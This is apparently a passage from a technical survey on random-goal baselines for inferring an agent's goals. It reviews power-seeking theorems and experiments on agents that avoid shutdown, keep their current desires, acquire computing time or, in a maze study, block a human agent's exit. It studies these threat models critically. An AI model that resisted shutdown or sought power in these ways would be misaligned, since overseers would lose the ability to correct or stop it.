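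According to their Theorem 6.13, if one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, then for most goal distributions the best long-run pattern is at least as likely to come from the larger set. The theorem requires that neither set share states with the other patterns the agent could reach, ignoring patterns that are never uniquely best. The fork meets this condition because the set on the right consists of staying at B1, B2 or B3, the set on the left consists of staying at A, and there are no other patterns.

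According to a corollary, if an agent can stay forever in one state and could also stay forever somewhere else, then for most goal distributions ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in that state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man example in which the player dies by going left, and the game then stays on the "game over" screen. The other directions lead to thousands of different long-run patterns, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown, which researchers often represent as a state with no exit.

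The corollary predicts where agents stop, but not how they get there. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will seldom settle on one spot in the middle, but it may well cross that spot on its way elsewhere. If a researcher counts entering the spot as the behaviour, the theorem makes no prediction about it. Irregular randomness in the environment can also make the copies inexact. Turner and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so researchers have to rely on simulation for them.

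### What a random agent does with more power

The theorems above concern agents that collect rewards state by state. Tarsney drops this assumption and considers decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and everything ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. An agent's strategy gives each outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. His random agent maximises expected utility, picks at random between equally good options, and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions:

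- It is symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- It is regular, so that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so that the chance of an agent that values all outcomes equally is zero.

Tarsney then distinguishes three degrees to which such agents favour the better of two positions. Weak convergence means that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the better position as the other one. Strict convergence means that the agent is more likely to choose the better position, and absolute convergence means that it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

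Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and his results depend on what "wider" means.

| Meaning of "more power" | What random agents do | Example with four end states |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: all the lotteries of the other position, and at least one more | Strict convergence, but not absolute | Right leads to A as well as to B1, B2 and B3, and 7/8 go right |
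| Interiority: the other position's lotteries lie strictly inside the range | Absolute convergence | The agent reaches its chosen end with probability 0.85 instead of 0.7, and all prefer this |
| Permuted inclusion: inclusion after relabelling the outcomes | Weak convergence only | The ordinary fork, where 3/4 go right |

In the inclusion example, three quarters of the agents prefer a B state and have to go right. The other quarter want A, which they can now reach either way, so half of them go right too. Inclusion never makes the choice certain, because an agent whose favourite outcome is available in both positions has no reason to prefer the more powerful one.

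Interiority removes these ties. In the example, the agent picks an end state and reaches it with probability 0.7, and the other three share the remaining 0.3 equally. A better tool raises the 0.7 to 0.85, which helps every agent that prefers some end states to others. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work the same way, though he considers it an idealisation to claim that they help with every goal. Where that claim holds, 100% of agents with random goals would take such a resource if it were free, so seeing the target agent take it for free is no evidence of what it wants.

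On the ordinary fork, going right gives more power only in the permuted sense, because we first have to relabel A as one of the B states. Tarsney uses another example to show that an option with more power in this sense may not attract a majority of agents. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes one of the two lower ones, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, one that prefers outcome 2 goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lower lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. Predicting a baseline rate therefore requires checking whether each option changes any agent's choice, as well as counting the options.

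Tarsney argues that survival usually increases power in the sense of inclusion, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could presumably also get by doing nothing. Free information also increases power, or at least never reduces it, since an agent can ignore what it learns. His results also imply that if one position is better in the sense of interiority, every agent with non-uniform utilities will run some risk of a bad outcome to get there, provided the risk is small enough.

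### Options that power cannot rank

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then none of these relations may apply. Tarsney proves that any measure of power, meaning any ranking of all possible positions, will sometimes fail to predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up, but four are enough to illustrate it. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Agents that are easy to please give utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Their expected utility is 1 in the first position, where they rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second, where they raise a good one. Agents that are hard to please give utility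 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others, so their expected utility is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Both groups treat the outcomes symmetrically, since any outcome can be the exception, but the easy-to-please agents choose the first position and the hard-to-please agents choose the second.

With independent uniform utilities, half the agents rule out the worst outcome, because doing so is better when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together, which happens half the time. The baseline rate in this environment can therefore be close to 0%, 50% or close to 100%, depending on the goal distribution, and a researcher can't choose between these rates by appealing to power in general.

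Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an expected utility maximiser, and almost every other position is worse for some maximisers. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. If an environment contains a position from which agents can achieve almost any end with near certainty, most agents with random goals will try to reach it, unless doing so requires large sacrifices or they can already expect to do very well without it. Where many agents of similar strength compete and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence.

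### Gallow's three biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that the possible values of each world are spread symmetrically around that average, and that how much Sia values one world is independent of how much she values another. He counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia chooses it from a menu of n acts with probability greater than 1/n.

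In a one-off choice, any two acts are then equally likely to be the better one (his Proposition 3). With three or more acts, however, they need not be equally likely to be the best. Gallow's Proposition 4 shows a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, under two further conditions. The values of all worlds must come independently from the same normal distribution, and the choice must be what he calls a grand-world decision, in which no world could result from two different acts. The probability that an act A is best then rises with

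$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world W if Sia chooses A. An act with a certain result scores 1, and an act with two equally likely results scores about 0.71. The average of two random values tends to be less extreme than a single one, so an act with a certain result is more often the best on the menu, and also more often the worst. If Sia chooses between one certain act and two coin tosses, each leading to different worlds, she picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

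The effect also has a limit. In a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen (Proposition 5), which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

Gallow finds the other two biases in decisions with several stages. One favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and could first change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. Changing them gives her one particular world, while keeping them gives her the better of two others. If the values of these worlds are identically distributed, keeping her desires is best two times in three. The other bias favours acts that leave more choices for later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, when she will face the same choice again, and so on through a long series. Waiting is best unless today's prize is better than all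 the later ones. The fork has the same structure, with A as today's prize.

Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival or resources. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent biased towards later choices is likely to risk its life. On resources, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

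Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts on survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could bring about the same outcome as a dead one. In a grand-world decision the two outcomes must differ, because each world includes the act that led to it, and Sia may care about the act. How outcomes are described also changes the baseline rate. At the fork where right also leads to A, 7/8 of agents go right if they care only about the end state, as in the table. If "A by the left door" and "A by the right door" get separate, independent rewards, four of the five possible results lie on the right, so 4/5 of agents go there. A researcher chooses between these descriptions when deciding whether to attach random rewards to end states or to whole histories.

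### Similar worlds and shared steps

One objection to Gallow's independence condition is that similar worlds should have similar values. Most agents would care about equally for two histories that differ only in which door the agent used, but his condition treats the values of those histories as no more related than the values of any other two. Gallow spreads probability this way because, if an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its desires, we should not favour some desires over others. That is a reason to give every world the same expected value, but not to treat their values as independent. For example, an agent can be equally likely to love or hate red rooms and still feel the same about all of them.

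The assumption matters on the fork. If B1, B2 and B3 are so alike that every agent values them equally, they count as one option, and the share of goals that favour right falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

Similarity can also raise a baseline rate. Suppose an agent has ten days to move a marker along a line, by at most one place a day, and only the marker's final position matters. It could instead spend the first day building a tool that lets it move the marker up to two places on each of the other nine days. It can reach 21 positions without the tool and 37 with it. If the positions have independent, identically distributed values, 16/37 of agents, or 43%, need the tool to reach their best position. The others can reach theirs either way, and if half of them build the tool, the baseline rate is 72%. But if every agent wants the marker as far as possible in one direction, they all build the tool.

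The marker also shows that comparing plans two at a time can miss how many of the best plans contain a given step, which a researcher needs to know to set a baseline rate. Given any two plans that end in different positions, one with the tool and one without, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either, as Proposition 3 implies. Yet building the tool is the first step of at least one optimal plan for every agent, and of every optimal plan for 43% of agents. At the fork, going left is as likely to beat "right, then B2" as to lose to it, and the same is true for B1 and B3, but three quarters of the best plans begin by going right.

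Gallow's results partly allow for this, since the bias he finds towards keeping more choices for later comes from counting the plans that share an early move. But he also expects the effects of new technology and enhanced cognition to be hard to foresee, which would make plans that rely on them less attractive to an agent biased against leaving things to chance. His propositions don't establish which effect is stronger, though a researcher can find out by counting in a single known environment.

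### Which of Thorstad's objections reach a baseline

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks whether results like these support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity, and raises five objections. Three of them mostly don't apply to a baseline, because it isn't a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the theorems establish something milder than the argument needs, such as a tendency to keep options open, that engineers might easily fix some of the threats the theorems describe, and that the agents in them lack moral understanding or motivation. He notes that most rearrangements of moral value would count against helping an old lady when one could instead mug, insult or murder her, but this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to do any of those things. Similarly, a baseline rate of 3/4 is not the probability that the target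 agent will go right.

His objection to simple models matters more. He says the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. If the target agent follows rules or weighs reasons in a way that no reward on states can capture, the random-goal ensemble contains no agents like it, and a low baseline rate may reflect that absence rather than an unusual goal.

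Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't account for what designers will do. He discusses Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's 2015 model, in which an agent spreads resources over several regions of the universe. If the agent doesn't care about a region, and stripping it would yield a net gain in resources for use elsewhere, the agent will strip it. Thorstad replies that designers could simply make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. Random goals are therefore a poor stand-in for the goals designers are likely to produce. A behaviour that is rare among agents with random goals might be common among agents trained for ordinary tasks, and a researcher using the random baseline would then mistake an ordinary goal for an unusual one.

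Thorstad's Dreamland Problem directly affects a baseline built from random goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad thinks the two possible responses both create problems for the theorems. The first is to say that a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, but then counting states no longer shows that agents avoid shutdown. The second is to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

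Dividing A into ten rooms that differ only in the number on the door produces the same effect on the fork. If each room gets its own independent reward, ten of the thirteen end states are on the left, and the baseline rate of going left rises from 25% to 77%. If the ten rooms share a single reward in each draw, the rate returns to 25%.

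## Choosing the distribution of goals

The same behaviour in the same environment can have very different baseline rates, depending on how the researcher draws the goals. This doesn't show up in the fork without discounting, because any tie-free distribution that treats the four end states alike gives a rate of 3/4. With discounting, the rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, and some of the choices that affect it look like minor technical details.

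### The range of the rewards

With end-state rewards uniform on [0,1] and zero at the junction, going right is optimal for 0.75γ of goals. That is 67.5% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 37.5% at 0.5. Suppose the researcher draws from [−1,1] instead, to include agents that dislike some of the end states, and leaves the junction at zero. An agent still goes right when γ times the best B reward exceeds the reward of A. The best of three draws from [−1,1] averages 1/2, and a draw for A falls below a number x in that range with probability (1 + x)/2, so

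$$P(\text{right is optimal})=\frac{1+0.5\gamma}{2}$$

The rate is now 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and 62.5% at γ = 0.5. So at γ = 0.5, most agents go left if their rewards come from [0,1] but right if they come from [−1,1].

Doubling each reward and subtracting 1 converts rewards on [0,1] to rewards on [−1,1]. Doing this to every state would not change any agent's choice, because doubling all rewards or lowering them all by the same amount preserves the ranking of policies. But the junction's reward stayed at zero, so an agent passing through it spends a step at the lowest possible reward on [0,1] but at the average reward on [−1,1]. If rewards were drawn from [−1,0], zero would be the highest possible reward, and going right would be optimal for 87.5% of goals at γ = 0.5.

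The researcher can avoid this problem by drawing the junction's reward from the same distribution as the others. Going right is then optimal for 1/2 + γ/4 of goals, which is again 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and 62.5% at γ = 0.5, and the range of the uniform distribution no longer matters. As γ approaches zero, this fraction approaches 1/2, because the agent cares only about the next state. Turner and colleagues make the same point about any rewards drawn independently from a single distribution.

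In environments that can end, the range of rewards matters even if every state gets a random reward. Suppose an agent can leave a game at any time and receives nothing afterwards. If all rewards are positive, it will never leave, and if all are negative, it will leave at once. So if a researcher draws rewards from [0,1], none of the random agents will quit. One solution is to treat "the game is over" as a state like the others, with a random reward that the agent receives on every later step.

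The researcher also needs to justify the choice of discount factor. The value the designers used in training is a natural starting point, but the target agent may in practice look less far ahead than that value implies. If nobody knows how far ahead the agent looks, the researcher can calculate the baseline rate for several discount factors.

### What the rewards attach to

A researcher can attach random rewards to states, to transitions, to end states only, or to whole histories.

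Rewards on states suit an agent that cares about what situation it is in, but they cannot make every behaviour the only optimal one. If an agent can stay in either of two rooms, for example, walking back and forth between them is never the only optimal policy, because staying in the better room is at least as good. Pacing is optimal only if both rooms have the same reward.

Rewards on transitions let an agent care about how it gets somewhere. In Taxi, for example, an illegal drop-off is penalised whatever state follows. However, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* points out that every policy is optimal for some reward function of this kind. A reward of 1 for each move the policy makes and 0 for every other move makes it the only optimal policy, whereas with state rewards a policy such as pacing can be optimal only by tying with others. Since transition rewards rule out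 no policy, the baseline depends entirely on how many goals favour each one. On the fork, switching from state rewards to transition rewards makes little difference. If every move, including staying put in an end state, gets an independent uniform reward, right is optimal for about 73% of goals at γ = 0.9 and 63% at γ = 0.5.

Assigning rewards only to end states suits cases where the earlier steps are just a means to a result. It keeps the calculations simple and prevents corridors and junctions from counting as goals. But the ensemble then contains no agent that values the earlier steps for their own sake, and many environments have no natural end states.

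Finally, a goal can give a value to each whole history, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. Such a goal can express a preference for keeping a promise or for visiting rooms in a certain order, which state rewards can't do unless the state includes a record of the past. The fork has four possible histories, three of them on the right, so independent values again give a rate of 3/4. But if the left branch has three doors that all open into A, and the agent may care which door it used, there are three histories on each side and the rate falls to 1/2.

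What counts as a different history matters far more in longer environments. For example, a machine might have a ten-position dial and four buttons, which turn the dial by one, two, three or four places. An agent presses a button six times. If its first press is the fourth button, the machine switches off for good and the later presses do nothing. The number of random goals that make it best to switch the machine off depends on which histories count as different.

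| What the agent assigns values to | Possibilities | Share of goals for which switching off is best |
|---|---|---|
| Each sequence of button presses | 4,096, of which 1,024 start with the off button | 25% |
| Each sequence of machine states | 3,072 with the machine on, 1 with it off | 0.03% |
| The final machine state | 10 dial positions, 1 off | 9% |

In the first row, an agent that has switched the machine off can still press the buttons in 1,024 sequences, and it may value one of those sequences for its own sake. No first press has an advantage over another, so agents with random goals have no tendency to keep the machine running. In the second row, these 1,024 sequences all look the same, so under almost every goal, the best history is one in which the machine stays on.

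Assigning an independent random value to each whole history is hard to defend as a model of real goals, because an agent could give one sequence of dial positions a very high value and another that differs in a single step a very low one. The number of values to draw also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Histories are most useful when the target agent plausibly cares about the order of events, but even then, drawing from a small family of rules about order is better than giving each history its own random value.

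### Sparse and simple goals

Drawing an independent reward for every state also produces complicated goals. In Taxi, specifying a goal would take 500 numbers, one for each state, while most goals that people can name can be described in a few words.

Sparse rewards reduce the complexity by leaving most states at zero. The simplest sparse goal on the fork rewards a single end state. Three of the four end states are on the right, and an agent whose target is one of them will go right at any discount factor above zero, because it has nothing to gain on the left. The baseline rate is therefore 75% even at γ = 0.5, where dense rewards on [0,1] gave 37.5%. With dense rewards, discounting can lead an agent to take a smaller reward nearby instead of a larger one further away, a choice that doesn't arise when only one state has a reward.

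For an intermediate degree of sparsity, the researcher can pick a number from one to four at random, then give that many randomly chosen end states a reward from [0,1]. Going right is then optimal for 0.375(1 + γ) of goals, or 56% at γ = 0.5. This is the fork's version of the sparse sampling that Xu and Rivera use for ten-state environments in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They also consider favouring lower numbers of rewards, or drawing from a high-variance distribution and discarding small values, but are unsure which method is most principled. They point out that if each goal has only a single reward, their coherence score will often be zero in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, because most policies there are not optimal for any such goal.

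The sign of a sparse reward matters. If the researcher draws the single reward from [−1,1], it is negative in half of the resulting goals, and the agent then only has something to avoid. For example, an agent that only wants to avoid B1 is indifferent between A, B2 and B3, so its first move depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The table collects the rates for going right on the fork.

| How the researcher draws the goals | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
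|---|---|---|
| End states from [0,1], junction zero | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| End states from [−1,1], junction zero | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| End states and junction from the same uniform range | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| All transitions from the same uniform range | about 73% | about 63% |
| One to four end states from [0,1], the rest zero | 71% | 56% |
| A single rewarded end state | 75% | 75% |
| Whole histories, with three distinguishable ways to reach A | 50% | 50% |

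A more general way to favour simple goals is to weight each goal by the length of its shortest description, with every extra bit halving its probability. The result depends on the language used. Suppose each goal names one state, and the language takes one bit to name A and three bits to name each of the B states. The weights are then 1/2 for A and 1/8 for each B, so only 43% of the total weight is on the right. In a language that takes two bits for each name, 75% is on the right. The swapping argument no longer guarantees a majority, because a swap can turn a goal with a short description into one with a long description.

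For goals with long or open-ended descriptions, there is no general way to calculate the length of the shortest program. Vanessa Kosoy's definitions of agency, one of which uses this kind of simplicity, have the same problem. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* says they need fewer assumptions about the distribution of rewards but seem incomputable. A researcher can avoid this problem by defining a small language of goals for the environment, such as "reach X", "avoid X" and "reach X, then Y", and sampling short expressions from it. The researcher then has to justify the choice of language, but readers can see what was chosen.

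### Goals that people might set

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that we have prior information about a target agent's goal, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, even if they find it hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Designers also often add small rewards for progress or for exploring unfamiliar states, and an outsider who knows the main task may not know which ones they used.

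This suggests two ways of drawing goals. A researcher can collect tasks that people give to agents in the environment and sample from the list, or start from the target agent's own task and vary the extra rewards around it. Goals drawn in either way tend to be more orderly than goals that assign a random reward to each state, and they reflect the correlations between states that people care about. For instance, few people who want a robot to put cups in the cupboard are indifferent to whether it breaks them.

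The two kinds of baseline can support different conclusions about the same behaviour. The software agent, for example, acquires more computing time than its task seems to need. If the researcher draws random rewards over everything that could happen on the company's network, most agents in the ensemble may acquire computing time too. If she draws from ordinary assignments, such as fixing a bug or sorting a mailbox, very few may do so. The behaviour would then be weak evidence that the agent values computing time for its own sake, but good evidence that it is pursuing something other than an ordinary assignment.

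An assigned-task baseline contains only goals that somebody thought of, so it can miss unintended ones, such as collecting keys in a game where the aim is to open chests. The goals that worry safety researchers are often of this kind.

### Goals that fit the agent's training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, include unintended goals, but only those compatible with training. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, represented as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training.

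In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others don't. They show that most training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

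1. Rewards in unvisited states had no effect on training, so rearranging them turns one training-compatible goal into another.
2. The shutdown state gives its reward only once. The agent can return to some other states again and again, and if the discount factor is high enough, its discounted visits to such a state add up to more than one.
3. If the agent prefers shutdown, the shutdown state must therefore have a higher reward than any of these recurrent states. Swapping its reward with that of a recurrent state produces a goal under which the agent avoids shutdown.
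4. With n recurrent states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it, and no partner belongs to more than one such goal. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine suitable states the share is at least 90%, and with 99 it is at least 99%. The number of suitable states depends on the discount factor. If an agent takes d steps to reach a state and can then stay there, its discounted visits to that state add up to $\gamma^{d-1}/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.9 this sum exceeds one for states up to 22 steps away, but at γ = 0.5 only for states one step away.

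Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for work on relaxing them:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set, with a uniform probability.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

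A uniform draw also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since one can double any training-compatible reward function and get another.

At the fork, the share of goals for which going right is optimal depends heavily on how rewards are treated. Suppose the fork is the new situation, A is shutdown, and rewards are drawn from [0,1]. If the agent receives A's reward only once, going right is optimal for 75% of goals at γ = 0.5 and for 99.97% at γ = 0.9. If it receives A's reward on every step, as assumed so far, the figures are 37.5% and 67.5%. If rewards are instead drawn from [−1,1] and the agent receives A's reward only once, the share at γ = 0.9 drops from 99.97% to 87%, because in about one goal in eight all three B states have negative rewards, and shutdown avoids an endless series of them.

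The last assumption on the list limits how much training can affect a baseline. If the agent can reach only states it didn't visit in training, and the researcher draws each state's reward independently, training provides no information about the rewards of the reachable states. The training-compatible goals then give the same baseline rate as unrestricted ones. Training changes the rate only if the old and new situations overlap. Suppose the designers trained the target agent in a smaller environment with only A and B1, each one step away. If it always chose B1, every training-compatible goal ranks B1 above A, and without discounting, all of these goals lead the agent right at the fork. If it always chose A, A is the best of the four end states for half of the training-compatible goals, and the baseline rate falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

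It is also hard to represent what happened in CoinRun with goals that assign a separate reward to each state. A level with the coin in a new place is a new state, so its reward can be anything, even if the goal rewarded reaching the coin in every training level. To express "reach the coin", a goal has to reward a feature that old and new states can share.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how agents extend their goals to new objects. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned a single goal object, and others learned one and then another. They then placed each of the 108 agents in mazes containing two objects. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object the agent reached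 first.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. This supports Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training produces something like a goal, at least in simple mazes.

The agents' behaviour also counts against the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly. An agent trained on red crosses could have learned to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses, and all three goals fit its training. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did, with the cross the most influential feature and black the least. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal without those features. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training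 could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

These were small image-processing networks of a type already known to favour shape, so the exact ranking of features may not apply to other agents. But if training favours some of the goals compatible with it, a researcher who weights them all equally is likely to get the baseline wrong. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. A researcher with such a model could use its predictions to weight the goals. She should base the model on the training of agents in general and not fit it to the target's behaviour in the test, because the baseline would then already reflect the preferences she is trying to infer.

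### Is any distribution neutral?

A critic could object that this makes the baseline arbitrary. If no goal distribution is neutral, the researcher can get a high or low rate by choosing the right one, and the comparison only reflects her assumptions. In an extreme example from Turner and colleagues, every goal in the distribution rewards only the shutdown state, so that state has the most POWER. Even what they call the maximum-entropy distribution, with independent uniform rewards on [0,1], spreads probability as evenly as possible only after someone has decided to put rewards on states and to use that range.

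Gallow responded to a related complaint in an online discussion of his draft. He agreed that his probability distribution over desires was the right thing to question, and said he had chosen the most natural one he could think of. But he said critics should name the distribution they would use instead, because otherwise it is unclear what they mean when they say an agent's desires are likely to favour seeking power. This is a fair demand of anyone who claims that most goals lead to some behaviour. It is less helpful to a researcher with one target agent, who needs a number and may have several natural distributions to choose from.

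Another reply is to require symmetry. Tarsney uses his conditions to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, since someone who knows nothing about them has no reason to treat outcomes differently. Symmetry does exclude the distribution in which every agent loves shutdown. But it constrains agents' choices very little on a fork with discounting and a junction reward fixed at zero, where two distributions can treat all four end states alike and still give opposite results. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all four end-state rewards come from [0.9,1]. The extra step reduces the value of even the best B state to at most 0.9, so no agent goes right. If the rewards come from [−1,−0.9] instead, every agent goes right to delay the loss.

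A more cautious reply relies on results that hold for whole families of distributions, such as the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney. With these results, a researcher can show which move random goals favour without defending a particular distribution. But they usually don't establish how strongly random goals favour that move, and to weigh the evidence, a researcher needs to know whether the baseline rate is 51% or 99%.

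The researcher can instead calculate the baseline under several defensible distributions and report the range. For the fork, these might be independent rewards on all states, a single rewarded end state, and end-state rewards from [0,1] with no reward at the junction. The baseline rate of going right is then between 67.5% and 75% at γ = 0.9, where the choice of distribution hardly matters, but between 37.5% and 75% at γ = 0.5, which readers should be told. The researcher should keep the list short and give a reason for each entry, because allowing every possible distribution always gives a range from 0% to 100%. She should also settle the list before she sees what the target agent does.

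If the range is too wide to be useful, she may be able to change the environment. In the fork, adding an empty passage on the left, with zero reward like the junction, brings the rate back to 3/4 for every symmetric, tie-free distribution over the end states.

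## Producing the comparison agents

A sampled reward function is a list of numbers, so the researcher has to turn it into an agent before she can count any behaviour. In a small environment whose rules she knows, she can calculate each agent's best policy exactly. In larger ones, she has to train a separate agent for each reward function or a single model that can act on any reward function. Trained agents make mistakes, which affect the baseline rate.

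### Exact solutions

Value iteration finds an optimal policy by repeatedly improving an estimate of what each state is worth. For one reward function, the steps are:

1. Give every state an estimated value of zero.
2. Replace each estimate with the state's own reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows, assuming the best action:
$$V_{k+1}(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')$$
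Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.
3. Repeat step 2 until the estimates barely change.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest expected value for the next state.

The researcher then records what this agent does, draws another reward function and starts again.

If the fork has rewards of 0.62 for A, 0.35 for B1, 0.81 for B2 and 0.10 for B3, and the discount factor is 0.9, staying at A forever is worth 6.2 and staying at B2 is worth 8.1. The junction is one step before B2, so it is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, and the agent should go right. But after five sweeps, the estimate is 2.54 for A and 2.51 for the junction, so an agent that acted on these estimates would go left. After the sixth sweep, the junction has the higher estimate.

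A researcher who stopped after five sweeps for every goal would get a baseline rate of 57% for going right, instead of the correct 67.5%. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so reducing the error a hundredfold can take 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

Value iteration can easily handle thousands of states, so Taxi's 500 are well within its range, although Xu and Rivera didn't solve Taxi exactly. The method becomes impractical when there are too many states to list, as with camera images, or when nobody can write down the environment's rules.

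### Random goals in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran the most extensive experiments that sample goals and solve for each one. They did this to map POWER, the average value an agent can attain from a state. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) used a maze with 31 open cells and drew each state's reward independently from the uniform distribution on [0,1]. Its captions give this distribution and the discount factor, but not the number of reward functions used for each map. Elsewhere in the series, Harris and Suo plot a few hundred sampled rewards at a time. A baseline rate near 75%, estimated from 300 goals, would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

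With one agent and a discount factor of 0.01, POWER was highest at the maze's junctions, where an agent has the most choice about its next step. At 0.99, it was highest in a few central cells that are not very far from any part of the maze. So if a far-sighted target agent heads for the middle, it may not want anything that is there. The maps don't show how many agents would make that move, but the researcher could count them using the same solved policies.

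Harris and Suo then added a second agent, so that one stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learned an optimal policy for each of its sampled goals while the AI agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze that policy, and the AI agent learned its own optimal policy against it. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed while it learns.

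The two agents' goals were independent, but combinations of positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. At a discount factor of 0.1, the human agent's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction. Across all 961 combinations of positions, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of −0.54.

In a further experiment, the agents could no longer occupy the same cell. The effect depended on how far ahead they looked.

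| Correlation between the two agents' POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so both had an interest in keeping apart. Under the same rule, a far-sighted AI agent had the most POWER when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was close enough to block the exit. Harris and Suo mention, without showing the data, that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

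The conflict also depends on defining rewards over both agents' positions. Each state in this maze is a pair of positions, so a random reward function makes each agent care where the other one stands. If each agent had cared only about its own position and the two could share a cell, neither would have affected the other, and the correlation would have been exactly zero. Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples and suggest trying other reward distributions.

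### Keeping the other agents the same

A random-goal ensemble is a fair comparison only if its members face the same other agents as the target did. Suppose a rival reaches the fork first and takes one of the three exits beyond the junction. Only two ends then remain on the right, so the baseline rate of going right, without discounting, drops from 3/4 to 2/3. If the rival takes A instead, every agent in the ensemble goes right.

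Replaying a recording of the rival isn't enough, because an agent with a different goal may do something the target never did, and the rival might have responded. The researcher needs the rival's policy, and should keep these things the same for the target and the ensemble:

- the other agents' goals and policies, or the distribution from which she draws them
- whether the other agents can adapt, and if so, how much time they have to do it
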